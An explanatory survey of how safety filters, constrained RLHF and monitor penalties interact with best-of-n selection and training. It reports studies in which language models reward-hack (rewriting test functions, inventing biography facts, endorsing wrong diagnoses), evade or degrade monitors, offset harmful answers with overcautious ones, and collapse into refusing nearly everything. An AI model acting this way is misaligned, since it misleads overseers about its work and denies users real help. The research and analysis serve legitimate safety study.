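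Unlike training, best-of-n selection can multiply the probability of any output by at most n, because a candidate can't win unless the generator produces it. The 10% in the table is almost at the limit of 10.6% (100 times 0.106%). Training on a graded reward could raise the oddly formatted outputs from one in a million to 90%, whereas choosing the lowest filter score out of 1,000 candidates would raise them only to about 0.1%.

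The KL divergence between best-of-n and the base policy has a simple formula too. Give each output a percentile u from 0 to 1 according to its rating, so that a random output from the base policy is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The highest of n draws then has density n · u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. It is an upper bound, because ties can only make the divergence smaller. If the generator always gives the same answer, for example, the divergence is zero for every n.

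A modest KL divergence is weak protection against rare misses. In the worked example, a policy that released only the filter's misses could have a divergence of just 6.8 from the policy that releases the first passing candidate.

### The winner's curse

The answer chosen by best-of-n selection tends to be worse than its rating. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the item's value. Suppose answer quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scorer adds an independent error with the same distribution. The top-rated of 100 answers then has an average rating of 3.5 and an average quality of 1.8. With 1,000 answers, the rating rises to 4.6 and the quality to 2.3.

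In this example, both the overestimate and the quality grow with n. Random error of this kind makes selection less effective but not harmful. Quality falls as n grows only if the errors are distributed differently, for example if the scorer rates a small group of bad answers extremely highly.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that quality does fall. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. A GPT-3 model then wrote many answers to each prompt, and the researchers checked the gold score of the answer that the proxy scored highest.

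As n increased, the gold score rose and then fell, even though the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gain in gold score with

d · (α − γd)

where α and γ are constants that depend on the proxy. They chose this curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The gain peaks at d = α/2γ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which means four times the KL divergence. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, the decline is slow. If the peak came at n = 100, the curve would reach zero at roughly 5 million candidates.

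Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 work found no explicit law for the amount of data. A larger generator didn't overoptimize more. Under reinforcement learning against the same proxies, the gold score rose and fell in a similar way, but the formula has ln d instead of d inside the brackets. In those runs a KL penalty worked much like stopping early, since the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

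None of these experiments had a threshold. A filter that only passes or blocks can't produce this curve by itself, because if the system takes the first candidate that passes, the unsafe share stays the same no matter how many candidates it could have drawn. The decline requires a rating that also ranks the candidates that pass. The results therefore apply to the usefulness scorer in the worked example, and to the filter only if the system also uses the filter's score to choose among passing candidates.

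### When more candidates make the result worse

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tried to work out in advance when the decline must happen. They treat an output's true reward as a function of its percentile u in the ratings. Their theorem says that, for any bounded true reward, the average under best-of-n either keeps moving in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. Which of four curves appears depends on how true reward changes with the rating at the two ends of the scale:

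| True reward at the lowest ratings | True reward at the highest ratings | Average true reward as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with the rating | Rises with the rating | Improves throughout |
| Rises | Falls | Improves, then declines (reward hacking) |
| Falls | Rises | Declines, then improves ("reward grokking") |
| Falls | Falls | Declines throughout |

In the simplest example, true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is an output's percentile as a fraction, and it peaks at about the 92nd percentile. With the maximum reward scaled to 1, a single random output averages 0.19. The output with the highest u averages 0.68 when chosen from 12 or 13 candidates, but only 0.27 when chosen from 100.

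The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose that true reward is u − u³⁰ + u¹⁰⁰⁰, which stays between 0 and 1. Its average under best-of-n is

n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 30) + n/(n + 1,000)

This climbs to 0.70 at n = 6, falls to 0.29 near n = 170 and then climbs towards 1. It changes direction twice, whereas according to the table it should have improved throughout. The proof fails because it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. A weaker version does hold, in which the average changes direction no more often than true reward does as ratings increase. If true reward rises with the rating and then falls, as in the u¹²(1 − u) example, the average still has at most one peak.

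The correction matters for filters because rare misses with very high ratings have little influence until n is large. A developer who sees steady improvement up to n = 50 might conclude that more candidates would be better still, even though the ratings that decide the result at n = 1,000 have had almost no effect yet.

Khalaf and colleagues propose choosing the n at which the average true reward peaks. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds this n from a sample of outputs with both ratings and true rewards. It can also tune two softer kinds of selection. Soft best-of-n picks a candidate at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with the rating. Best-of-Poisson varies the number of candidates at random. When ratings are uniformly distributed, it closely matches the exponential formula from the last section, with a KL divergence at most 0.007 higher for the same average rating.

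To test this, they generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, scored them with a reward model, and treated those scores as the true reward. They then reversed the order of the scores within the top 5%. From about n = 50 upwards, tuned soft best-of-n achieved around 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

A second, less artificial test used small reward models trained on the preferences of a larger one, with 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When true reward rose and then fell as selection got stronger, tuning the strength found the peak. In cases where selecting by the small model's ratings lowered true reward from the start, the best setting was not to select at all.

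HedgeTune needs measurements of true reward, which could be hard to get for the unsafe candidates a filter misses. In the worked example, someone who carefully checked 10,000 passing candidates would find only about 11 unsafe ones. That is a small sample for tuning, particularly if the unsafe candidates' ratings vary.

### Drawing from the top group

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that earlier work used the wrong measure when it found best-of-n inferior to more complicated methods. Because developers mostly train and test reward models on comparisons, they measure the win rate, which is how often the chosen output is truly better than a random one from the base policy. A tie counts as half a win.

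Let ε be the rate at which the reward model and the truth disagree about which of two random outputs is better. Up to a constant factor, the win rate of best-of-n falls short of any comparison policy's by no more than

n · ε · ln(1/ε) + (a term for good outputs that n draws may not include)

The first term is the loss from reward hacking, which grows with n, while the second term shrinks. Sriraman and Block prove that when n is well chosen, no other method that only samples and scores candidates can do much better in the worst case.

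They also propose a variant that removes the need to keep n small. The system draws n candidates and releases a random one from the top 1/M of the ratings. As n grows, this approaches the base policy conditioned on a rating above a fixed cut-off, which amounts to the first-pass rule with a threshold on usefulness. No output becomes more than roughly M times as likely as under the base policy, and the reward-hacking term stops growing with n.

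In the worked example with M = 20, this method would choose at random from the top 50 of 1,000 passing candidates. Even if unsafe candidates always rated highest, it would choose an unsafe one only about 2% of the time, compared with 65% for best-of-n. With 10,000 candidates, its rate would still be about 2%, while best-of-n would almost always release an unsafe one. The drawback is that the user gets a typical answer from the top 5% instead of the best one.

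But win rate seems a poor measure of safety, because it counts how often an output is better and ignores by how much. An answer that causes a disaster counts no more against a generator than one that is slightly too long. If 1% of released answers are disastrous, the win rate falls by at most one percentage point. The paper shows that a small ε doesn't guarantee a small loss in expected true reward. Best-of-n could therefore be close to optimal by win rate and still release far too many unsafe answers that the filter missed.

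### Penalizing unfamiliar candidates

Another approach lowers the ratings of unusual candidates before choosing the winner. In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) analyze methods that subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy. With a KL penalty, a candidate's rating falls by β times the negative logarithm of its probability under the base policy. They show that a randomized version of this method is equivalent to optimizing for the worst error in the ratings, with larger errors allowed for rarer outputs. The rating can be too high by up to 0.7β for an output that the base policy produces half the time and 6.9β for one it produces one time in a thousand.

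A second method penalizes a candidate for differing in meaning from the other candidates. In experiments by Ichihara and colleagues, a much simpler rule based on sentence length did about as well as these methods or better. Protection may be needed even with fairly few candidates. They cite an earlier result in which best-of-n began to get worse beyond n = 16 when a quarter of the preference labels used to train the reward model were wrong.

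Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure unfamiliarity differently, by training a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network's prediction error is larger on answers unlike those it saw in training. The system subtracts a multiple of that error from each answer's rating and releases the answer with the highest adjusted rating.

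They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three sets of reasoning problems, with up to 512 candidates per problem. They trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and, after the arrow, at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
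| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BigBench-Hard. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best, so using the reward model's scores there led to worse choices. In one GSM8K example, the reward model gave one of its highest scores to a long, wrong answer that didn't follow the required format. With the penalty, that answer dropped to 996th out of 1,000.

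The design of the small network also mattered. Predicting the features of a random network, a common way to detect novelty, worked much less well. A more accurate predictor also worked much less well, apparently because it predicted strange answers too well to flag them.

Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety, though they tested it only on problems with a correct answer. For a safety filter, it would probably work best on misses caused by something unusual in the output, such as the misread format in the last section. It would help less with misses where the output looks ordinary, such as the cases where the Claude Code filter mistook a routine request for consent.

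## Language models trained to keep harm under a limit

Developers can also train a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm under a limit. In the best-known version, the limit applies only to the average over many answers, which makes it harder to tell whether answers crowd near the limit.

### How Safe RLHF works

The method comes from *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. Giving a single overall preference forces people to weigh helpfulness against harm, so Dai and colleagues asked them to judge helpfulness and harm separately.

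The crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked answers to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. For a question about how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal on helpfulness but below it on harmlessness. The crowdworkers agreed with each other on 69% of helpfulness judgments and 67% of safety judgments, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

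Two models learn from these labels. The reward model gives each answer a helpfulness score R, such that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B is

σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The cost model gives each answer a harm score C. It is trained on the harmlessness rankings with the same formula, and on the safe and unsafe labels by treating σ(C) as the probability that an answer is harmful. C is therefore a log-odds score, like the filter score t in the simple models above, and its natural threshold is 0.

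Dai and colleagues would have liked every answer to have a cost of 0 or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every answer a model might give, so they settled for a limit on the average:

E[C(x, y)] ≤ −d

They trained in three rounds, with a limit of 0 in the first and −3 in the other two.

During training, the model maximizes reward minus λ times cost, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier, the price on harm. After each step, the price changes according to how far the average cost is from its limit:

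ln λ (new) = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost + d)

In the first round, λ started at 1 and the step size α was 0.01. λ would rise by about 5% in one step if the average cost was 5 above the limit, and fall by about 5% if it was 5 below. The algorithm rescales the two goals so that their weights add to one, so helpfulness and harm count equally at λ = 1, and harm gets four fifths of the weight at λ = 4.

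Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of its answers to the test prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round of training. Helpfulness also improved. The researchers also trained models with seven fixed penalty weights for harm, between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable weight.

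### Where the cost settles

By complementary slackness, the average cost should end up exactly at the limit whenever the limit matters. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive the ideal policy for a given λ:

π(y) ∝ p0(y) · exp((r(y) − λ · c(y)) / β)

This is the earlier exponential formula with the reward replaced by reward minus λ times cost. Raising λ never raises the average cost, so a simple search can find the λ that brings the average cost to the limit.

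This formula makes no sharp distinction between answers just below the limit and those just above it. On the hard prompt from earlier, the base policy's costs average 2 with a standard deviation of 1. If reward doesn't depend on cost, bringing the average down to the limit of 0 requires λ/β = 2, and the costs are then normally distributed around 0 with the same spread. About 38% of answers lie within half a unit of the limit, but half of all answers are over it, and a filter that blocked every answer above 0 would reject that half.

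Chittepu and colleagues tested the idea without training the generator, using best-of-n to select the answer with the highest r − λc. As predicted, the average cost exceeded the limit when λ was below the calculated value and met it when λ was above. That value was 0.6 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. But harmlessness ratings from an outside judge, GPT-4o-mini, hardly changed between λ = 0, 0.6 and 2. The researchers point out that the judge's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings were strongly correlated (0.73, against 0.13 for the reward and cost models they used for evaluation), so both ratings may have reflected general quality. That is a reasonable explanation, but the cost models might also be measuring differences that have little to do with harm.

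Training curves are more complicated than the theory suggests. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to models that take images as well as text, and capped λ because uncapped updates could make training collapse. At the start, the untrained model's average cost was over the limit, so λ rose quickly to its cap and stayed there while unsafe answers became less likely. Then λ, reward and cost all oscillated, with cost staying near the limit as training pushed for higher reward. Finally, reward and cost levelled off and λ fell from its cap to zero.

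The middle phase is the closest thing in this work to an observation of outputs held at a limit. But the curve tracks an average, so it would look the same whether every answer was close to the limit or some were very safe and others very unsafe.

The last phase suggests that the average cost did not stay at the limit. The update rule lowers λ only while the average cost is below the limit, so λ can't fall from its cap to zero unless the average spends a good deal of time below it. Once λ reaches zero, the limit no longer influences training. The average may have stayed low because training had produced answers that scored well on helpfulness at low cost, and moving back towards the limit would not have raised that score.

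Training a model to keep harm under a limit seems to improve safety less than training for safety alone. On the test set that Ji and colleagues built, LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with their harm limit beat the original model in 57.9% of safety comparisons and 77.0% of helpfulness comparisons. The same model trained only on safety won 95.7% of its safety comparisons. This is what one would expect if training stops reducing harm once the model meets the limit and from then on improves helpfulness.

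Detecting crowding requires the costs of individual answers, which Dai and colleagues plotted before training and after each round, using a separate cost model trained on data from all three rounds. Alpaca's answers were split almost evenly on either side of 0. The first round shifted them towards lower costs, and the second reduced the number above 0. In the third, the answers moved towards higher reward while most stayed on the safe side of 0. This description fits a broad movement away from 0 better than a build-up just below it, but it doesn't include the share of answers in a narrow band under the limit, which is the most important number here.

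When Dai and colleagues tried to provoke bad answers, they found one that looks more like output at the edge of what passes. After the first round, they asked the model about the ideal murder weapon. It said that it couldn't answer, discussed which knives and guns would suit the purpose, and then repeated that it couldn't answer. They call this partial harmfulness and see it as an intermediate state on the way to being both helpful and harmless. The answer combines the wording of a refusal with harmful content, as we might expect from a model under pressure to satisfy both scores. But this is only one example, and after the third round the model fully refused the same question.

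### Safe answers that make up for unsafe ones

A model can satisfy a limit on average harm while still giving unsafe answers. For example, three answers with harm scores of −2, −2 and +3 average −0.33, which satisfies a limit of 0 even though the third answer is unsafe. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. A model can exploit it by being extremely cautious on prompts where caution barely reduces helpfulness, which lets it give harmful answers on prompts where those answers score higher on helpfulness.

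Peng and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a model whose average harm score was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average made the model no safer, because it already met that limit.

Rectified policy optimization (RePO) stops safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones by replacing the cost C with max(C, 0). An answer with a cost of −10 then counts as 0, the same as an answer with a cost of −1. In practice, the algorithm trains on the safe answers in each batch for helpfulness alone and on the unsafe ones for helpfulness minus λ times cost. The multiplier λ never falls, and it rises towards a cap whenever a batch contains an unsafe answer.

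The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF on two small models. The first two columns of results come from the cost model used in training, and the third comes from GPT-4.

| Model | Average cost | Cost of 0 or less | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B with RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
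| Llama3.2-3B before training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B with Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B with RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

In the Llama model trained with Safe RLHF, low-cost answers clearly compensate for high-cost ones. The average cost is almost 7 units below 0, even though 23% of the answers have a cost above 0.

These figures also suggest that most of the safe answers were not crowded near the limit. The unsafe answers in that row have costs above 0, so the safe ones must average below −6.92/0.767, or about −9.0. On the log-odds scale, a cost of −9 corresponds to an estimated chance of harm of about one in 8,000. The same calculation gives an average of at most −13.6 for the Llama model trained with RePO. Some safe answers could still lie just under 0, since a few extremely low costs can pull an average down a long way. But if most of them did,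 the rest would need implausibly low costs to produce these averages.

GPT-4 judged a smaller share of answers safe than the cost model accepted, and the gap widened with training. It was 20 percentage points for Alpaca before training, 39 after Safe RLHF and 24 after RePO. The gap would widen if training exploited errors in the cost model, but this evidence is only suggestive because the two evaluations mostly used different prompts. GPT-4 also found large improvements, so much of the gain carried over to another judge. Peng and colleagues think this rules out overfitting to the cost model, but some overfitting could still explain the rest of the gain.

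### What stricter limits do to the margin

RePO closes the loophole by restoring a threshold for each answer, and in theory that should restore the pull towards the threshold too. If helpfulness rises with cost at slope a, the ideal policy's density at cost c is proportional to

p0(c) · exp((a · c − λ · max(c, 0)) / β)

When λ is larger than a and p0 is roughly flat, this density peaks at 0, so answers are most common exactly at the limit. A fraction a/λ of answers exceed the limit, which is 10% when a = 0.5 and λ = 5.

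The averages in the table don't look like this. RePO creates such a peak only when helpfulness rises with cost, and perhaps it didn't on most of the test prompts. A test on ordinary harmful requests might contain few prompts where a slightly riskier answer is slightly more useful. The cost model may also have separated safe and unsafe answers so widely that few possible answers fell in between, which would fit the two clusters that Dai and colleagues saw in their cost model's scores.

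Another way to address the weakness of averages is to require statistical confidence that the average meets the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, do this in two steps. During training, they add a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to the average cost and compare the sum with the limit. Afterwards, they test the model on prompts held back from training, compute an upper confidence bound on its average cost, and release the model only if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

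The guarantee covers the average cost, not the cost of each answer. If the costs had a standard deviation of 10, a model tested on 4,000 held-out prompts would pass at 90% confidence with an average only about 0.2 below the limit. The training step probably does more than the test to discourage very low costs from offsetting very high ones, because it penalizes spread.

In 30 trials with a small Qwen model, the procedure never returned a model that broke the limit. That is consistent with the promised failure rate of at most 10%, since 30 successes imply a true failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence. But every candidate passed the final test, so the trials did not show that the test can reject a bad one. In a separate comparison with a Llama model, the researchers set the limit at 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. Safe RLHF met the first three limits but missed −9 and −12, whereas the high-confidence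 version met all five. The researchers ran each setting only once.

The researchers trained the cost model in these experiments only on comparisons between answers, leaving out the safe and unsafe labels that Dai and colleagues had included. Adding the same constant to every cost leaves the comparisons unchanged, so this training doesn't tie a cost of 0 to the line between safe and unsafe. Keeping the average cost below 0 therefore doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety. Still, GPT-4 rated the high-confidence model's answer as more harmless in 46 of 100 comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 29, which suggests that the cost model was at least ranking answers sensibly.

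Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is over the limit:

average reward − λ · max(average cost − limit, 0)

In the earlier example, where utility peaked at a score of 3 and the limit was 0, an ordinary penalty with a weight of 4 left the score one unit inside the limit. With this penalty, any weight above 3 leaves the score exactly at the limit, because there is no reward for going further once the penalty is zero. Developers only need a weight that is large enough, rather than exactly right, but this leaves no margin inside the limit.

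Pandit and colleagues offer a proof that average harm can exceed the limit by at most ε if rewards lie between −R and R and the penalty weight λ is at least R/ε. That minimum should be 2R/ε, because breaking the limit could raise the average reward from −R to R. A policy that exceeds the limit by up to 2R/λ may therefore still score higher, after the penalty, than one that stays within it.

They acknowledge that the fixed penalty applies to average harm and not to each answer, and argue that a limit on every answer would make training brittle. Safe answers can therefore still compensate for unsafe ones. Any reduction in unsafe answers must come from lowering the average or from their other change, a new cost model.

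That cost model learns only from safe and unsafe labels. Pandit and colleagues argue that comparisons can push a safe answer's cost above 0 just because it was judged less safe than another safe answer, and that comparisons outnumber labels as the number of answers per prompt grows. Five answers to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels. They also found the older model oversensitive to words such as "dangerous". It gave an unsafe score to a reply that warned the user against attempting a fraud, calling it dangerous and unethical.

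Human judges compared the new system with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. For harmlessness, they preferred the new system's answers 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times. For helpfulness, the counts were 602 and 503. Since the two systems differ in both the cost model and the penalty, the comparison doesn't show which change helped. On 120 jailbreak prompts, the new cost model rated 106 of the new system's answers safe and 22 of Safe RLHF's, but the new system had been trained against that cost model.

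The comparison between the cost models is harder to interpret. Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model accepted 94 of 1,000 answers (9.4%) from the Safe RLHF generator. Peng and colleagues found that it accepted 90.6% of the answers from Alpaca trained with Safe RLHF. Different prompts could explain some of this gap, but its size suggests that the two groups used the cost model differently.

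### Working close to the boundary on purpose

Some developers intend their models to give answers close to the boundary. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., OpenAI, August 2025) describes training a model to give the most helpful answer that the safety policy allows. OpenAI's earlier training taught models to comply fully or refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This works for openly malicious requests but poorly for dual-use topics such as biology and cybersecurity, where a student and an attacker might ask the same question. A general explanation of how a computer virus spreads is fine for both, while working code may not be. Safe-completions training therefore judges whether the answer is safe, rather than what the user seems to intend.

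A refusal can earn some of the reward for helpfulness by giving a reason and offering a safe alternative. OpenAI's graded penalty for harm has an advantage over a pass/fail reward close to the boundary. Under pass/fail, an answer slightly over the line loses as much reward as a dangerous one, so making a failing answer less harmful doesn't raise its reward unless it then passes. When the penalty grows with severity, a small overshoot loses little reward, so the failures that remain should be milder.

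OpenAI used the method in GPT-5 and found that it improved safety, especially on dual-use prompts, made the remaining failures less severe, and made answers much more helpful. These results held both in comparisons of production models and in controlled experiments. They are fairly good evidence that aiming for the limit of a policy doesn't have to cause more harm than refusing. They don't show how close the safe answers came to that limit, because failures could also become rarer and milder if most answers stayed well inside it.

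Staying far from a boundary can make a model less helpful. When Chittepu and colleagues raised λ from the calculated 0.6 to 2 in the best-of-n experiment, helpfulness fell and harmlessness improved only marginally, as measured by the reward and cost models. Ball and Haupt's smallest model was a more extreme case, refusing nearly everything.

The case for working close to the boundary depends on how accurately the cost model locates it. In Safe RLHF, the cost model classified answers as safe or unsafe with 95.6% accuracy in the first round but only 85.9% in the third, after Dai and colleagues had added prompts designed to expose weaknesses. The third-round model misclassified about one answer in seven, so a cost just below 0 is weak evidence of safety. After the first round, they lowered the limit on the average cost from 0 to −3, which gives some protection against a cost model that is slightly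 too lenient on all answers. The lower limit gives much less protection against a particular kind of harmful answer that the cost model scores at −10, because every such answer helps the generator meet the limit.

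## Language models penalized for outputs that a monitor flags

Developers can subtract a penalty from the reward each time a monitor flags an output, instead of limiting average harm. A monitor here is a safety filter that checks outputs during training, whether or not it also blocks anything for users. When flags become rarer, the generator may have stopped producing the bad behaviour, or the monitor may have stopped detecting it.

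Suppose a model cheats on 40% of its tasks and the monitor catches 90% of the cheating, so it flags 36% of outputs. After training, the monitor flags 2%. If it still catches 90% of the cheating, the model now cheats about 2% of the time. But the model could also be cheating as often as before, with the monitor catching only 5% of it. To tell these cases apart, developers need to measure how often the trained model really cheats, using a check that played no part in training, and what share of known bad outputs the monitor now catches.

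### When a penalty makes cheating unprofitable

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, measured both. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on three tasks with loopholes in the reward:

- In the coding task, the model can replace the function that tests its program and collect the full reward for a wrong solution.
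- In the medical task, patients suggest a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. Agreeing with a wrong suggestion earns half as much as a correct answer.
- In the biography task, the reward gives double weight to the number of factual claims, so inventing facts pays.

They used two kinds of monitor. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the generator's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The other was a much larger language model, Qwen3 235B, which rated each output for reward hacking. In the basic set-up, the penalty for a flag was as large as the reward for a correct answer. They ran every setting ten times with different random seeds.

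These basic penalties mostly failed on the coding task, where most runs still ended with more hacks than correct solutions. The model trained against the judge solved 12.7% of the test problems, barely more than before training, and the models trained against the probe did slightly worse than before training.

A short calculation explains part of this failure. The model earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that runs, and loses 3 points when the monitor flags it. Let q be the share of problems it can solve honestly, h the monitor's hit rate and f its false-alarm rate. A successful hack then earns 3.5 − 3h on average, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3q − 3f. Honest attempts pay better when

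h − f > 1 − q

The model could solve about 35% of the problems around the time hacking began to rise sharply, so the difference h − f had to exceed 0.65. The table shows this difference, measured before training, for several of the monitors.

| Monitor | Hit rate | False alarms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, standard threshold | 51% | 10% | 0.41 |
| Probe, lower threshold | 88% | 40% | 0.48 |
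| Qwen3 235B judge | 67% | 4% | 0.64 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |

Neither the standard probe nor the judge reached 0.65. Hacking would have earned at least as much reward as honest work even if training had left both monitors unchanged, so the failed runs don't prove that the model learned to evade them.

Other results do show the monitors getting worse. In three of the runs that trained against the judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. The simulated monitors flip the true labels at random, so their errors have no pattern for the model to learn. The one with 70% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as the judge, despite its smaller difference. Another judge, GLM 5.1, started with almost the same hit and false-alarm rates as Qwen3 235B, but the model trained against it solved 19.4% of the problems after training. Accuracy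 before training was therefore a poor guide to how well a monitor would work during training.

The inequality also suggests that making honest work easier would reduce hacking. When Wong and colleagues mixed easier problems into the training set, hacking took over in 60% of the unmonitored runs, compared with 100% on the standard set.

### Heavier penalties and discarded outputs

Penalties worth half a correct answer did nothing to stop hacking. Larger penalties, and thresholds that flagged more outputs, suppressed it better but created more pressure to evade the monitor. To measure the effect on the probe, Wong and colleagues gave the same text to the trained model and the base model and compared the probe's scores. The more the penalty dominated the reward early in training, the further the probe's scores tended to drop, although the correlation was weak (−0.24).

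In the heaviest setting, the penalty was proportional to the probe's score, up to twice the reward for a correct answer. Four in ten of those runs collapsed into useless answers that received little or no penalty. The Qwen3Guard experiment ended similarly, with a model that refused nearly everything.

A gentler option is to discard flagged outputs, so that the model learns nothing from them. This kept the probe's scores from dropping, but kinds of hacking that the probe had missed from the start still spread. Discarding had no benefit with the judge.

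Even discarding outputs according to their true labels failed in four of ten runs. An output that replaced the test function was labelled a hack only if its solution was also wrong, so outputs that replaced the function but solved the problem stayed in the training data. The model learned from them to replace the function.

In one run, the monitor deteriorated even though the model never hacked. The monitor was a probe with a low threshold, and at first it flagged about 60% of outputs, all of them false alarms. By the end it flagged almost none. When Wong and colleagues tested the probe on known hacks, its hit rate had dropped from 89% to 48%. This decline would not have been apparent from the disappearance of false alarms or from the true rate of hacking, which stayed at zero.

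### Biographies with more claims and fewer true ones

In the biography task, the detail score counts factual claims and reaches its maximum of 1 at fifteen. Correctness is the share of those claims that a checking model finds supported by the opening of the person's Wikipedia article. Unmonitored training raised detail from 0.30 to 0.96, while correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11. So a typical biography went from four or five claims to at least fourteen, of which about one in nine was supported. Some of the unsupported claims may be true, because the checking model had only part of the article.

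| | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Trained without the extra weight on detail | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Trained with it, unmonitored | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Basic judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Basic probe | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The improved versions of the judge and probe used lower thresholds and easier training examples. Wong and colleagues also switched to a more capable judge, and they discarded outputs that the probe flagged instead of penalizing them. The improved judge cut the hacking rate by 86 percentage points, and the improved probe cut it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of hacks in test examples but caught only about 30% of those that appeared as hacking spread.

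With the improved judge, correctness recovered only to 0.32, compared with 0.49 for the model trained without the loophole. A developer who looked only at an overall score would also have chosen the unmonitored model, which invents facts. Adding the three scores with equal weight, less a small penalty for overly simple writing, gives 1.46 for that model and 1.25 for the one trained with the improved judge.

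The same changes worked better on the medical task. The improved probe and judge each reduced agreement with wrong diagnoses by more than 22 points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe-trained model lost 1.2 points of accuracy, and the judge-trained model lost none. The improved probe worked even though it wrongly flagged nearly half of acceptable answers in testing, so a monitor that discards far too much can still be useful if enough good examples remain.

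### Using the verdict as a reward or passing gradients through the monitor

In those experiments, the monitor's output affected training only as a number in the reward or as a decision to discard an output. Developers can also pass gradients back through the monitor, so that training directly adjusts the generator's parameters to lower the monitor's score. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) compared the two methods in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*.

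They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on programming problems with an exploitable grader. Before this training, the model almost never cheated, but ordinary reinforcement learning made it cheat often. They had already built monitors that took the model's activations as input, using example solutions that a different model had written, and they kept these monitors fixed during training. Their main monitor caught all 278 cheating responses in a test set and wrongly flagged 14 of the 275 others.

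The first method deducted points for flagged passages and also withheld the reward for passing the tests if a response had enough flagged text. The second left the ordinary reward unchanged and used gradients through the monitor to lower its high scores. Each version was trained three times for 720 steps, twice the usual length. Fixed rules, independent of the monitors, measured how often the models cheated by checking their final answers for known exploits.

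When the monitor's verdict was used as a reward, cheating stayed near zero in all three runs, both with the main monitor and with a simple linear probe. The models also solved more unseen problems honestly than the model trained without a monitor. A third, cruder monitor flagged so much ordinary text that the reward collapsed by step 90, and the researchers stopped that run.

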